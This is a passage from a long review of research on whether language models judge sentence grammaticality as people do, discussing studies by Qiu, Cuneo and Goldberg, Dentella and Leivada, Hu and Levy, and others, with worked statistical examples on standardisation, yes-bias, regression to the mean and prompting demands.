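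Here is an invented example. The better sentences average 0.4 points higher than the worse ones. Sentences of the same type differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.6, and runs of the same sentence differ with a standard deviation of 0.3. If we treat all the ratings as independent,

$$t = \frac{0.4}{0.67\sqrt{2/400}} \approx 8.4$$

and if we average the runs and compare eight sentences with eight,

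$$t = \frac{0.4}{0.60\sqrt{2/8}} \approx 1.3$$

The first result looks overwhelming, but the second isn't significant. In the human data, changing the test removes only four contrasts from the two-tailed count, because each sentence has about 13 ratings from different people.

On 30 of the remaining 37 contrasts, ChatGPT's average ratings went in the same direction as the linguists' judgments, and on only two did they differ significantly in the opposite direction. The count is probably lower because ChatGPT's ratings depended more than people's on the particular words in a sentence, so a construction could be rated clearly bad with one verb and passable with another. This matters for a claim about grammar because a rule about a construction should hold whichever words fill it. The fairer Likert comparison is therefore 75% for ChatGPT and 87% for people, and the higher figures from the t-tests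 overstate the agreement with linguists.

### What standardising does to "no difference"

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT's ratings differed in size from people's. In the Likert task, they found no difference between the groups (0.00) and no interaction between group and grammaticality (−0.01, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.05). They concluded that ChatGPT's grammatical competence closely matches the human participants'.

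Before running this test, however, they had converted each participant's ratings to z-scores, which removed any difference in overall leniency. (Since every ChatGPT session had only one test sentence, a "participant" here is presumably a batch of separate sessions.) Because half the sentences are good and half bad, the good ones must average about as far above zero as the bad ones fall below it. For ChatGPT these averages were .56 and −.56.

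That leaves only one number free to differ between the groups, which is the gap between good and bad sentences in standard deviations. It was 1.12 for ChatGPT and 1.13 for people. With two equal halves, half the gap squared gives the share of the variance in ratings that goes with grammaticality:

$$\left(\frac{1.12}{2}\right)^2 \approx .31$$

The linguists' division of sentences into good and bad accounts for about .32 of the variation in people's ratings and nearly the same share in ChatGPT's. The narrow interval is evidence that the shares are similar, not just a failure to find a difference. But the result would be the same if ChatGPT had never rated any sentence below 5.

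In magnitude estimation, the gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences was .91 for ChatGPT and 1.06 for people, so grammaticality accounted for about 21% and 28% of the variance. Qiu and colleagues describe ChatGPT as more conservative here and suggest that it may mentally repair some errors, reading "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if it had "to the daughter". That may be right, but because the ratings were standardised, the smaller gap shows only that less of ChatGPT's variation lined up with grammaticality. It can't show that ChatGPT used a narrower range than people.

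Raw ratings can reveal differences that standardising would reduce or hide. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a language model judged ability from sentences with "even" or "only". People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", while the model's averaged 1.41 and 5.00. Both gave higher ratings for "only", but the estimated difference was 3.58 points for the model and 2.20 for people.

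### Long-distance dependencies and backgrounded content

In "What did Gabriel say that she ate?", "what" is the object of "ate", although it stands at the front of the sentence. Linguists call this link a long-distance dependency. Some constructions make such links less acceptable. Replacing "say" with "grumble", for example, makes the question sound worse to many speakers, even though "Gabriel grumbled that she ate the pies" is fine. Linguists have called these constructions islands since John Ross's 1967 thesis, because words can't move out of them.

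Most theories explain islands by rules of syntax. Cuneo and colleagues instead start from the explanation that the two parts of such a sentence have conflicting functions. A question makes the thing asked about prominent, while "grumble" draws attention to how Gabriel spoke and pushes what he said into the background. "What did Gabriel grumble that she ate?" therefore sounds bad because it foregrounds and backgrounds the same content.

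A negation task with no long-distance dependency measures how backgrounded something is. If someone says "She didn't learn about the Civil War while reading the news", she probably did read the news. The negation doesn't affect that part of the sentence, so it counts as backgrounded. If we change "while" to "by", she probably didn't read the news, so the reading is less backgrounded. The theory predicts that questions about something inside the "by" phrase will sound better than questions about something inside the "while" phrase.

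Cuneo and Goldberg had tested this in 2023 on 680 people, using 144 ordinary sentences and the questions and relative clauses made from them, according to *Addressing a challenge to the Backgroundedness account of islands* (Goldberg, Cuneo and Fergus, 2024). The more backgrounded the content, the lower people rated the questions and relative clauses. Backgroundedness had much less effect on ratings of the ordinary sentences. Momma and Dillon replied that two yes/no features could explain the data just as well: whether the clause is an optional addition (an adjunct), and whether the sentence describes more than one event. Goldberg and colleagues then asked 98 new participants to count the events. When they added these counts to the analysis, backgroundedness still predicted the ratings and the number of events didn't.

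Linguists still disagree about what causes islands, but the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't depend on the cause. It only tests whether the model's ratings show the same interaction as people's.

### GPT-4's version of the interaction

In January 2025, Cuneo and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 144 items. They asked for acceptability ratings with the integer-only prompt about Marcus. To measure backgroundedness, they told GPT-4 to assume that "Marcus didn't write her a letter" was true and asked "Did Marcus write her a letter?", requiring an integer answer with 1 for no and 5 for yes. They sent all the prompts separately and in random order, so GPT-4 never saw a question next to its matching statement, or an acceptability rating next to a backgroundedness rating.

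Their ordinal model has this form, leaving out the random effects:

$$\eta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 B + \beta_3 (L \times B)$$

Here $\eta$ is the hidden acceptability scale, $B$ is GPT-4's own backgroundedness judgment, and $L$ is 1 for a sentence with a long-distance dependency and 0 for an ordinary one. The theory concerns $\beta_3$, which measures how much more backgroundedness lowers acceptability in sentences with a long-distance dependency than in ordinary ones. The estimate was −1.82 (p = .004). GPT-4's ratings thus showed the same interaction as people's, in a task that few people outside linguistics would think to write about.

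The analysis has features that weaken the comparison. If GPT-4 gave nearly all the ordinary sentences a 7, their ratings had little variation for backgroundedness to predict. An interaction is then almost guaranteed once backgroundedness predicts the other ratings, so it adds little evidence beyond that correlation. Cuneo and colleagues also describe strong correlations with people's judgments but give no coefficient, so we can't tell how closely the ratings agree sentence by sentence.

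The remaining difficulty is that the test sentences within each construction are very similar. Goldberg (2026), in *Lessons from LLMs for Human Language*, describes the materials as 12 constructions with 12 sentences each. GPT-4 could have learned whether each construction allows questions and whether negation affects it without connecting the two. Goldberg and colleagues could answer this for people, because backgroundedness still predicted the ratings among sentences that differ only in their verb ("say", "grumble") and among those that differ only in the meaning of the adjunct. Cuneo and colleagues report no such analysis within constructions for GPT-4.

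### New sentences

A model's training data may also have included the experiment. The human study appeared in a journal in 2023 with its data online, and Sprouse and colleagues' ratings are on a public website. The *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences come from published articles, many with the asterisk that marks them as unacceptable. Qiu and colleagues reused those sentences, so their results can't rule out that ChatGPT's training data contained some of the answers.

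Cuneo and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their experiment with new sentences (144, by Goldberg's count). They also added the it-cleft, as in "It was a letter that Marcus wrote", a type of dependency that the human study hadn't used. The interaction appeared again, with an estimate of −.29 and much stronger statistical support (z = −9.80, against −2.84 before). The smaller coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a smaller effect, because coefficients from such models also depend on how much variation the random effects account for.

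This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was reciting stored ratings. The comparison with people is weaker, since the only human ratings are for the original sentences. The paper also doesn't describe how the researchers made the new ones. If they kept the old frames and exchanged names and verbs, the new sentences would guard against memorised items better than against memorised patterns. New sentences also can't rule out that GPT-4 learned from linguistics articles what speakers learn from conversation. Linguists have discussed for decades which constructions are islands, and their articles recommend the negation test by name.

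### The effect of emphasis

To test whether backgroundedness affects acceptability or only correlates with it, Cuneo and colleagues tried to vary how backgrounded the recipient was in a short dialogue. In the emphasis condition, Sam says "Marcus didn't write HER a letter", and Chris asks "Then who did Marcus write a letter?" In the other condition, "her" is in lower case. GPT-4 rated Chris's question in both conditions. The capitals should foreground the recipient and so make the question sound better.

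Cuneo and colleagues analysed the 72 questions whose ratings averaged below 6 without emphasis. The capitals raised the average rating of these questions by 0.44 points (t = 8.48). Cuneo and colleagues conclude that the context has a causal influence on GPT-4's ratings.

It very likely does, but the design doesn't show that foregrounding is responsible. Only the emphasis condition included the instruction "Please focus on the part in ALL CAPS", so the two conditions differ both in the capitals and in an explicit request to attend to one word, the one the question asks about. These differences may have helped GPT-4 interpret the clumsy question, which could raise a rating without any change in what is backgrounded.

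The choice of items causes a separate problem. Cuneo and colleagues picked the 72 questions because they had low ratings without emphasis, then compared those same ratings with the ones from the emphasis condition. Some items will have been low partly because of a quirk of that exact prompt, and such items tend to rise under any other prompt. This is regression to the mean. If the two conditions have the same overall mean $M$ and the same spread, and their ratings correlate at $r$, then items selected for a low average $m$ should rise by

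$$(1 - r)(M - m)$$

even if emphasis does nothing. Suppose all 144 questions averaged 5.5 and the selected half averaged 4.5. With a correlation of .9, we'd expect a rise of 0.1 from selection alone. It would take a correlation of .56 to produce the whole 0.44. At temperature zero the same prompt gives nearly the same rating each time, so the correlation between two similar prompts is probably high, and selection probably explains only part of the effect. But the size of that part is unknown.

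The selection could also disguise another known effect of context. *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's ratings become compressed when they read a sentence in a document, with low ratings rising and high ones falling. If the capitals merely increased the weight that GPT-4 gave to the context, its ratings might be compressed in a similar way, and an analysis of the low half alone would show only the rise. Analyzing all 144 questions would help, as would choosing the low-rated items using a separate set of ratings.

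The human experiment behind this one avoided these problems. In *Evidence for a Discourse Account of Manner-of-Speaking Islands*, Lu, Pan and Degen (2024) used capitals in both conditions, on the verb in one ("John didn't WHISPER that Mary met with the lawyer") and on the object in the other ("the LAWYER"). No participant saw the same item in both. A separate question confirmed that the capitals changed what participants took to be background, a check that Cuneo and colleagues don't report for GPT-4. The 94 participants rated "Then who did John whisper that Mary met with?" .23 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when the object was in capitals than when the verb was. GPT-4's 0.44 points are about .07 of its scale. The comparison is rough, because capitals on the verb push the object into the background and plain lower case doesn't.

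Lu and colleagues also produced the island effect without capitals by adding a manner adverb to "say", a verb that normally allows such questions. *Manner-of-Speaking Island Effects*, a summary of the data from the published version, reports that "Then who did John say softly that Mary met with?" scored .24 lower than the question without "softly". This comparison would be a cleaner test for a model because it requires no instruction about capital letters.

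Cuneo and colleagues recommend repeating their work on open-weight models with scores based on probabilities, which would also let researchers change the training data to see what the effect depends on. They want tests on other constructions and on languages other than English, and they write that GPT-4's judgments can't replace experiments on people. They say they lacked the time and space to reconcile their results with the low accuracy Dentella and colleagues found.

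Goldberg stated the conclusion less cautiously in an April 2026 talk, saying that people avoid combining constructions with incompatible functions, that context affects how compatible they are, and that "GPT-4 does the same". The interaction on two sets of sentences supports this claim reasonably well. The evidence for the part about context is one experiment whose two conditions differed in more than emphasis.

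### Numeric ratings from other models

Later studies mostly find the same broad agreement and show more clearly where it stops. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) used a number-only prompt with a scale from −3 to +3 for generics, which are general statements such as "Tigers have stripes". GPT-4.1's acceptability ratings for 64 generics correlated with the human averages at .79. These sentences are all grammatical, so the ratings reflect how people decide whether a generalisation is fair. The result extends the case to acceptability that has little to do with syntax.

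Johnsen tested harder syntax, asking GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B to rate 80 sets of sentences in English and Norwegian from 1 to 5. One construction was the parasitic gap, as in "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?" The gap after "in" is allowed only because there is another after "to". Filling the first gap with "it" makes the sentence ungrammatical. GPT-4 scored 100% on the English parasitic gaps. On questions that draw one phrase out of two coordinated clauses ("Which book did John read and Mary review?"), it matched the expected ratings on 83% of English items but only 29% of Norwegian ones. Its ratings on the Norwegian items were off by an average of two points.

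These scores measure agreement with linguists' labels rather than people's ratings, since the expected rating was always 5 or 1. Some of the test sentences can also be rated correctly without the grammatical knowledge they are meant to test. To show that a model knows which auxiliary verb to move in a question, Johnsen contrasts "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" with "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" The bad version adds a "had" that belongs to neither clause and leaves both original auxiliaries in place, so a model could reject it without knowing anything about clause structure. The classic error, "Is the boy who crying will go outside?", would be a better test.

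*Almost native (?)* (Catasso, 2026) compares ratings of 150 German sentences in context from 200 native speakers and five AI systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The systems agreed well with speakers on clearly good and clearly bad sentences. On regional and social variants, they followed the norms of standard German more strictly than speakers did and tended to treat the five-point scale as binary, while speakers gave more graded ratings.

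Interactions and small differences between conditions have proved harder to reproduce than overall ordering. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) reran human studies on language models and found general agreement, but in one study the models often flattened or reversed the differences between conditions found in people's ratings. Results can also differ within a model family, as with the two Llama models that Orth and colleagues tested on conditionals. GPT-4's success with backgroundedness therefore doesn't establish that other models would succeed, or that other interactions would be reproduced.

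## The case that models' answers show no stable grammar, and the reply

Most studies that compare models with people average each model's answers, which hides whether a model answers the same question the same way each time. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, treated that consistency as a condition for human-like competence. A speaker who has learned the English past tense accepts "I ate an apple" and rejects "I eated an apple" every time. If a model has learned the rule, its judgments should also be correct, and they shouldn't change when a researcher repeats the question.

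Dentella and colleagues allow people some lapses, because people get tired, lose concentration or press the wrong key. A model does none of these things, so they expect it to be at least as stable as a person. They think we should doubt that a model has human-like competence if its judgments are inaccurate or unstable.

### Eighty sentences, ten times each

They asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were two versions of GPT-3, which they call davinci2 and davinci3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The 80 sentences covered eight phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples of each. Many were of types that people also find hard, such as nested clauses with a verb missing, or comparisons like "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did". Each model judged every sentence ten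 times at default settings, which gave 800 answers per model.

For comparison, 80 native speakers answered the same question by pressing one of two keys. Each person saw the ten sentences for one phenomenon ten times each, in random order.

The models were right 57% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The last two columns below can be calculated from the other two because exactly half the sentences were grammatical.

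| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" overall | "Yes" to grammatical | "Yes" to ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

None of the models did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. People did well above chance on both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and their advantage over the models came from the ungrammatical ones.

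Dentella and colleagues measured stability in two ways. An oscillation is an answer that differs from the previous one about the same sentence, and a deviation is one that goes against the majority for that sentence. Five yeses followed by five noes contain one oscillation and strict alternation contains nine, but both contain five deviations. The models oscillated on an estimated 18% to 26% of occasions and averaged 1.84 deviations per ten answers. People were steadier than the models on the ungrammatical sentences, and only people became more accurate and more stable with repetition.

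When Dentella and colleagues kept only the majority answer for each sentence, the share of yes answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%. Accuracy on the ungrammatical sentences fell, so random noise wasn't hiding correct judgments. The group concluded that the models had learned neither the relevant rules of grammar nor the meanings of the words.

### Unstable answers from a stable model

The accuracy results are stronger evidence for this conclusion than the instability. At default settings, these models drew their answers at random from a probability distribution. If a model says "yes" to a sentence with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance that two consecutive answers differ is

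$$2p(1-p)$$

With $p = .87$ this is .23, within the range that Dentella and colleagues estimated. At temperature zero the same model would answer "yes" nearly every time. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, also object to stability measures on the grounds that the temperature setting determines how stable a model is in a zero-shot test. Oscillations show that a model gives some probability to both answers, which is a reason to doubt that it has a firm rule, but those probabilities may be stable.

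People and models were also tested differently, in ways that could make people more consistent and help them improve. The participants judged 110 sentences in about nine minutes, and only 12 of those sentences were different, so they could remember their earlier answers. A model that answers each prompt in a separate session has no earlier answers to learn from. The participants also saw good and bad examples of one construction next to each other, while the models received all eight phenomena shuffled together.

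### Katzir's argument about competence

A wrong answer would matter less if a model could know a rule and fail to apply it. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that this excuse is available only to people. Like Chomsky, he puts people's trouble with nested clauses down to limited memory, and he points out that with more time they often succeed. Their recovery shows that they had the knowledge all along, or the competence, as linguists call it. Katzir asked ChatGPT what the mouse did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", then told it to think longer, and it still found the sentence impossible to interpret. In his view a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so a wrong answer means that the knowledge is wrong. (He applies this to successes too, and grants that GPT-4 generally handles such sentences.)

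Katzir also argues that models can't separate what is grammatical from what is likely. He gave ChatGPT the sentence opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. It chose "are", which is common but doesn't agree with "duck". "Destroys" is grammatical, though it is a strange verb to use with a duck.

The first argument assumes that a model's answers fully reflect what it has learned, and a failed answer can't establish that. Hu and Levy, for example, would look for the competence in string probabilities instead. Later results also weaken the claim that extra time doesn't help. Goldberg and colleagues tested models on deliberately confusing comprehension questions. GPT-4 scored 81%, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, scored 100%. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may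 not explain the whole gain, but Katzir's one exchange with GPT-3.5 is no longer a good guide to what more computation can do.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical versions of a sentence. The probes succeeded to some degree in all 25 models, but only from the point where the two versions diverge. So the models' internal activity carries some information about grammaticality, whether or not their answers reflect it. This doesn't fully answer Katzir, because the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical is usually also an unlikely word.

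### The reply: matched pairs and divided speakers

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, object that the original question tests a model's grasp of the term "grammatically correct" as well as its grammar. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the feature being tested, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The grammatical sentence got the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except for nested clauses, where people were right only 47.1% of the time.

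The probabilities also predicted which sentences people would accept. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, so less probable sentences have higher surprisal. The higher a sentence's surprisal relative to its partner's, the fewer people called it grammatical, with correlations of −.74 for davinci2 and −.67 for davinci3.

Hu and colleagues then looked at the human answers person by person. Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's errors to factors such as fatigue and distraction, along with some variation between speakers. But on sentences with "himself" and "themselves", the participants formed two groups, one that followed the labels and one that accepted everything. One of the sentences labelled ungrammatical has a foreman who "saved themselves", which is fine for a speaker who uses "themselves" for one person. Fatigue is unlikely to have affected only those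 speakers. Likewise, 43% of judgments on sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" went against the label.

Ratings from other speakers support this objection to the labels. Goldberg and colleagues asked 120 people to rate seven sentences that Dentella and other colleagues had labelled in a later paper. "Dogs dogs dog dogs", labelled grammatical, averaged 2.08 out of 7. "More people have been to Russia than I have", labelled ungrammatical because the comparison makes no sense, averaged 4.85. With 4 as the boundary, people's averages contradict the labels for five of the seven sentences, so a model that matched every label would match ordinary speakers poorly. Goldberg and colleagues count six, but only by treating an average of 3.76 as acceptable.

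Hu and colleagues' last objection is that people had to choose between two keys, while the models could answer freely and the researchers coded the replies. When the models were given the same instructions as people, including the choice between C for correct and N for incorrect, the "yes" bias disappeared in every model tested except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were then more accurate than people, even by the original labels. Format affects models' answers outside grammar too. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that putting questions into yes/no form significantly changed models' answers across several tasks and three languages. But davinci3's accuracy remained near chance after it lost its "yes" bias, so the bias can't have been the main reason for its low accuracy.

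### The original authors' rejoinder

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answer that this was a different test, because fewer than half of the sentences came from their study and it used a choice between two sentences instead of a judgment of one. In their view, a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so judging it doesn't require a second sentence. If surprisal reflects grammaticality, some threshold should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. They searched for the best threshold in Hu and colleagues' data, but its accuracy was only .60 for davinci2 and .58 for davinci3, almost the same as in the original experiment.

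They are right that the reply didn't simply rescore the old sentences. But the threshold result is less damaging than it looks, because every additional word adds to a sentence's total surprisal. A long grammatical sentence can easily have a higher total than a short ungrammatical one, even in a model that orders every matched pair correctly. The result does show that raw surprisal is no substitute for a judgment of a single sentence. The ratings that Sprouse and colleagues collected show that people can make such judgments fairly well, although those ratings were for different sentences.

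Leivada and colleagues also found that Hu and colleagues had counted one model's answer, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a correct C. That answer is hard to defend as a judgment, but coding errors like this can't explain GPT-4's success, which the original authors later reproduced.

In a follow-up study, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) call it a paradox to describe models as human-like while ruling out a task that works for humans. This is a good argument against the phrase "human-like", but a weaker one against the claim that a model has learned grammar, since a model can fail a task for several reasons. In the 2023 paper, they dismissed one of these reasons, that the models couldn't perform the task at all, because no model returned an error message. But language models readily answer questions they handle badly, so the absence of error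 messages is little evidence that they could perform the task.

### What a "yes" bias does to ratings

On a rating scale, a bias towards "yes" becomes a tendency to rate everything too high. If the shift is the same for every sentence, the ranking of the sentences doesn't change. In this invented example, Model 1 adds two points to people's average ratings, and Model 2 gives high ratings that are unrelated to people's. A sentence rated above 4 counts as acceptable.

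| | Label | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | good | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Sentence B | good | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Sentence C | bad | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Sentence D | bad | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation with people | | | 1.00 | .00 |

Both models accept all four sentences, so both score 50%. Correlation measures each rating from the model's own average, so adding two points to every rating has no effect on it. Model 1 would score 100% with a cut-off of 6, while no cut-off would get Model 2 above 50%. Accuracy against a fixed label therefore can't distinguish a lenient judge from one that doesn't notice grammar at all. (A real shift is rarely this tidy. If it pushes several sentences up to 7, their order is lost.)

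We can estimate which kind of model Dentella and colleagues had. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity from bias, supposes that each answer compares a sentence's position on a hidden scale with a cut-off. If $H$ is the share of yeses to grammatical sentences and $F$ the share to ungrammatical ones, sensitivity is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the hidden positions are normally distributed with equal spread for both kinds of sentence, the best accuracy that any cut-off could give is $\Phi(d'/2)$. From the percentages in the first table, this comes to about 59% for davinci2, 63% for davinci3 and 59% for ChatGPT. Removing the bias would therefore gain davinci3 about seven points and the others two at most. Their explicit answers contained little information about grammaticality, with or without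 the bias, which fits what happened to davinci3 under Hu and colleagues' prompt.

### Retests on newer models

GPT-4 did much better. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, published in a journal in July 2025, Dentella and colleagues tested it in September 2023 on four of the original phenomena, with the same ten repetitions. GPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, against 76.1% for people. It recognised 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which implies that it rejected about 67% of the ungrammatical ones. People still did better on the ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues say that GPT-4 didn't show the "yes" bias because it beat chance on those sentences. By these figures, however, it still said "yes" about 63% of the time, so a weaker bias remained.

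GPT-4's answers oscillated 12.5% of the time and people's 9.6%, a small but significant difference. The number of deviations and the accuracy of majority answers didn't differ significantly. The paper still concludes that models aren't sensitive to grammaticality in the way people are, and it warns that GPT-4 may have seen the test sentences online. But most of the large gap that the same researchers reported in 2023 is gone.

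*Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reports the most critical test of a later model. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, assessed 16 sentences. It correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones, the opposite of a "yes" bias. One of the three was "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which classic theories of reflexive pronouns also rule out. On a four-point acceptability scale, o3-mini rated most of the 24 sentences fully acceptable and put only one of the ten partially acceptable sentences in the right category. This suggests that it has trouble with the middle of the scale, but the sample is tiny, the labels came from the linguistics literature, and the study had no human ratings for comparison.

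Human data matter here because some of o3-mini's other errors resemble people's. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which has the same fault as the sentence about Russia that people rated 4.85. It also accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which is missing a verb. Goldberg and colleagues' participants rated a nearly identical sentence only 1.71, but they rated a version with all its verbs even lower, at 1.44, so the missing verb probably wasn't what they were reacting to. GPT-4o showed the same preference on new sentences of these two types, but its ratings were higher than people's. It gave 5 to the sentence with the missing verb and 3 to the complete one.

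Outside grammar, the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found that newer models had a weaker "yes" bias on a set of medical questions. This lowered their accuracy, because a disproportionate number of the correct answers were "yes". A "yes" bias can raise or lower a model's score depending on the mix of labels, a problem Dentella and colleagues avoid by using an even split.

Fewer studies have directly retested stability. Murphy and colleagues ran their prompts three more times and got very similar accuracy, so o3-mini's errors look more like stable mistakes than inconsistent answers. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) also asked every question three times to measure stability, but its questions tested comprehension. For numeric ratings, the closest evidence is still Orth and colleagues' finding that repeated ratings of conditionals agreed well.

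## The case that prompting tests a reporting skill, not the model's grammar

Davinci3 answered questions about grammaticality at close to chance, even after discounting its bias toward "yes". Yet it assigned a higher string probability to the grammatical sentence in most of the matched pairs that Hu and colleagues wrote. One explanation is that answering a question about a sentence takes a separate skill, which a model can lack even if it has learned the grammar.

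Hu and Levy argued in 2023 that a prompt such as "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" tests both whether a model has learned a generalisation, such as subject-verb agreement, and whether it can apply that generalisation to a quoted sentence and report the result. A wrong answer may be a failure at either task. Hu and colleagues later gave the extreme case of a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model but couldn't answer the question.

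A small calculation shows why failures are harder to interpret than successes. Suppose a model has learned a share $k$ of the contrasts in a test, correctly reports a learned contrast with probability $r$, and otherwise guesses between two answers. Its accuracy is

$$kr + \frac{1 - kr}{2} = \frac{1 + kr}{2}$$

If accuracy is 60%, $kr = .2$. The model may have learned a fifth of the contrasts and reported all of them, or learned all of them and reported a fifth. If accuracy is 95%, $kr = .9$, so $k$ and $r$ must each be at least .9. The calculation assumes that every correct answer comes either from luck or from the same grammar that the model uses to produce sentences. Some of the evidence below casts doubt on this assumption.

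### Hu and Levy's experiments

Hu and Levy tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and two GPT-3.5 models, which Dentella and colleagues call davinci2 and davinci3. To test grammar, they used 345 minimal pairs from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP, two benchmarks that cover agreement, islands, reflexive pronouns and other parts of English syntax.

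In the direct method, Hu and Levy checked which sentence of a pair had the higher string probability. The Flan-T5 models don't simply predict text from left to right, so for these they hid one word at a time and summed the log probabilities of the hidden words. They compared the direct method with three kinds of prompt: a short question, an instruction that began "You are a helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that came after the sentence. Each kind had a yes/no version for single sentences and a forced-choice version for pairs.

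They also tested word prediction, where the difference between the prompts is easiest to see. The short question is about which word is most likely to come next, and it ends with an unfinished sentence, so the model can answer by continuing that sentence. The longer question puts the unfinished sentence first, followed by "What is the best next word? Answer:", so the model has to answer using a sentence that came before the question. If it did this perfectly, it would give every word the same probability as it does when it continues the sentence without a prompt.

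The direct method nearly always did best. The exceptions Hu and Levy list in their English experiments involve word prediction and a plausibility test, not grammar. Every model that beat chance was more accurate when the prompt contained both sentences than when it contained one. Prompted preferences also correlated less with the direct ones as the task and wording moved further from next-word prediction.

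The comparison with single-sentence prompts was somewhat unfair, though, because the direct method only had to rank two sentences, while accuracy on yes/no questions also depends on how lenient a model is.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, removed this handicap by checking only whether the odds of "Yes" were higher for the good sentence. The paper tested whether 17 open models, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters, had learned where English puts stress. For example, if Mary gave her teacher one book and nothing else, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true. Yes/no prompts were still the weakest of the three methods overall, behind forced choice and string probabilities, so leniency can't be the whole reason models do worse when they judge one sentence at a time.

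Hu and Levy conclude that a failure under prompting can't establish that a model lacks a generalisation. Their evidence supports this well, but it doesn't show that direct measurement is always better. In a small follow-up with davinci3 on Chinese minimal pairs, the direct method got about 60% right and forced-choice prompts got about 80%. Hu and Levy also tried only three prompt wordings, gave no worked examples, and tested six models that are all now old.

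### Competence and performance

Hu and Levy suggest that the distinction between competence and performance could apply to models, whereas Katzir holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. A model's competence would be the information in its string probabilities, and its performance would be its responses to prompts. On this account, worked examples or room to reason can improve a model's answers by helping it use information it already has.

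The analogy is useful but imperfect. String probability also depends on what a sentence is about, as the example of the moons showed, so it is not a direct measure of competence.

Work on models' internal activity suggests that they represent grammaticality at least partly separately from string probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the copies, then tested it on standard grammar benchmarks. In all six open models, the probe judged single sentences more accurately than the model did when prompted for a yes/no answer, even with worked examples in the prompt.

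This supports the claim that prompted answers miss information that a model has. But the models had at most 9 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, so they should be among the worst at answering questions. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability, between .09 and .47 depending on the model and benchmark. If a model has grammatical competence, its string probabilities may be only one imperfect sign of it.

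### Task demands and small models

If answering a prompt takes a separate skill, having to answer should lower weaker models' scores more. Hu and Frank (2024) tested this prediction in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They took the idea from research on children, who often fail a test because of its task demands, meaning challenges unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

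Task demands differ from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds a demand on reading, so a child who fails may still be good at sums.

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. They used 650 pairs from BLiMP and the matched pairs based on Dentella and colleagues' sentences. For the prompted version they asked which of two sentences was "more grammatically correct in English", once in each order. They measured the cost of prompting as a demand gap, the difference in log-odds between direct accuracy $a_D$ and prompted accuracy $a_P$:

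$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a_D}{1 - a_D} - \log\frac{a_P}{1 - a_P}$$

A model that scores 90% directly and 60% when prompted has a gap of 1.79 in log-odds. If the prompted score rises to 80%, the gap falls to 0.81.

The gap shrank as models grew, but the evidence for this is weak for grammar (p = .046). In two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, the gap was fairly flat, and prompted accuracy stayed near chance at every size. Mistral had only one model, so only Gemma, with two sizes, and Llama 2, with three, could show the gap shrinking within a family. The result was clearer for word prediction (p = .005). For that task, Hu and Frank also followed one OLMo model through its training. Its direct predictions soon became good and levelled off, while its prompted ones kept improving. They didn't run this analysis for grammar because even the fully trained model did badly when prompted.

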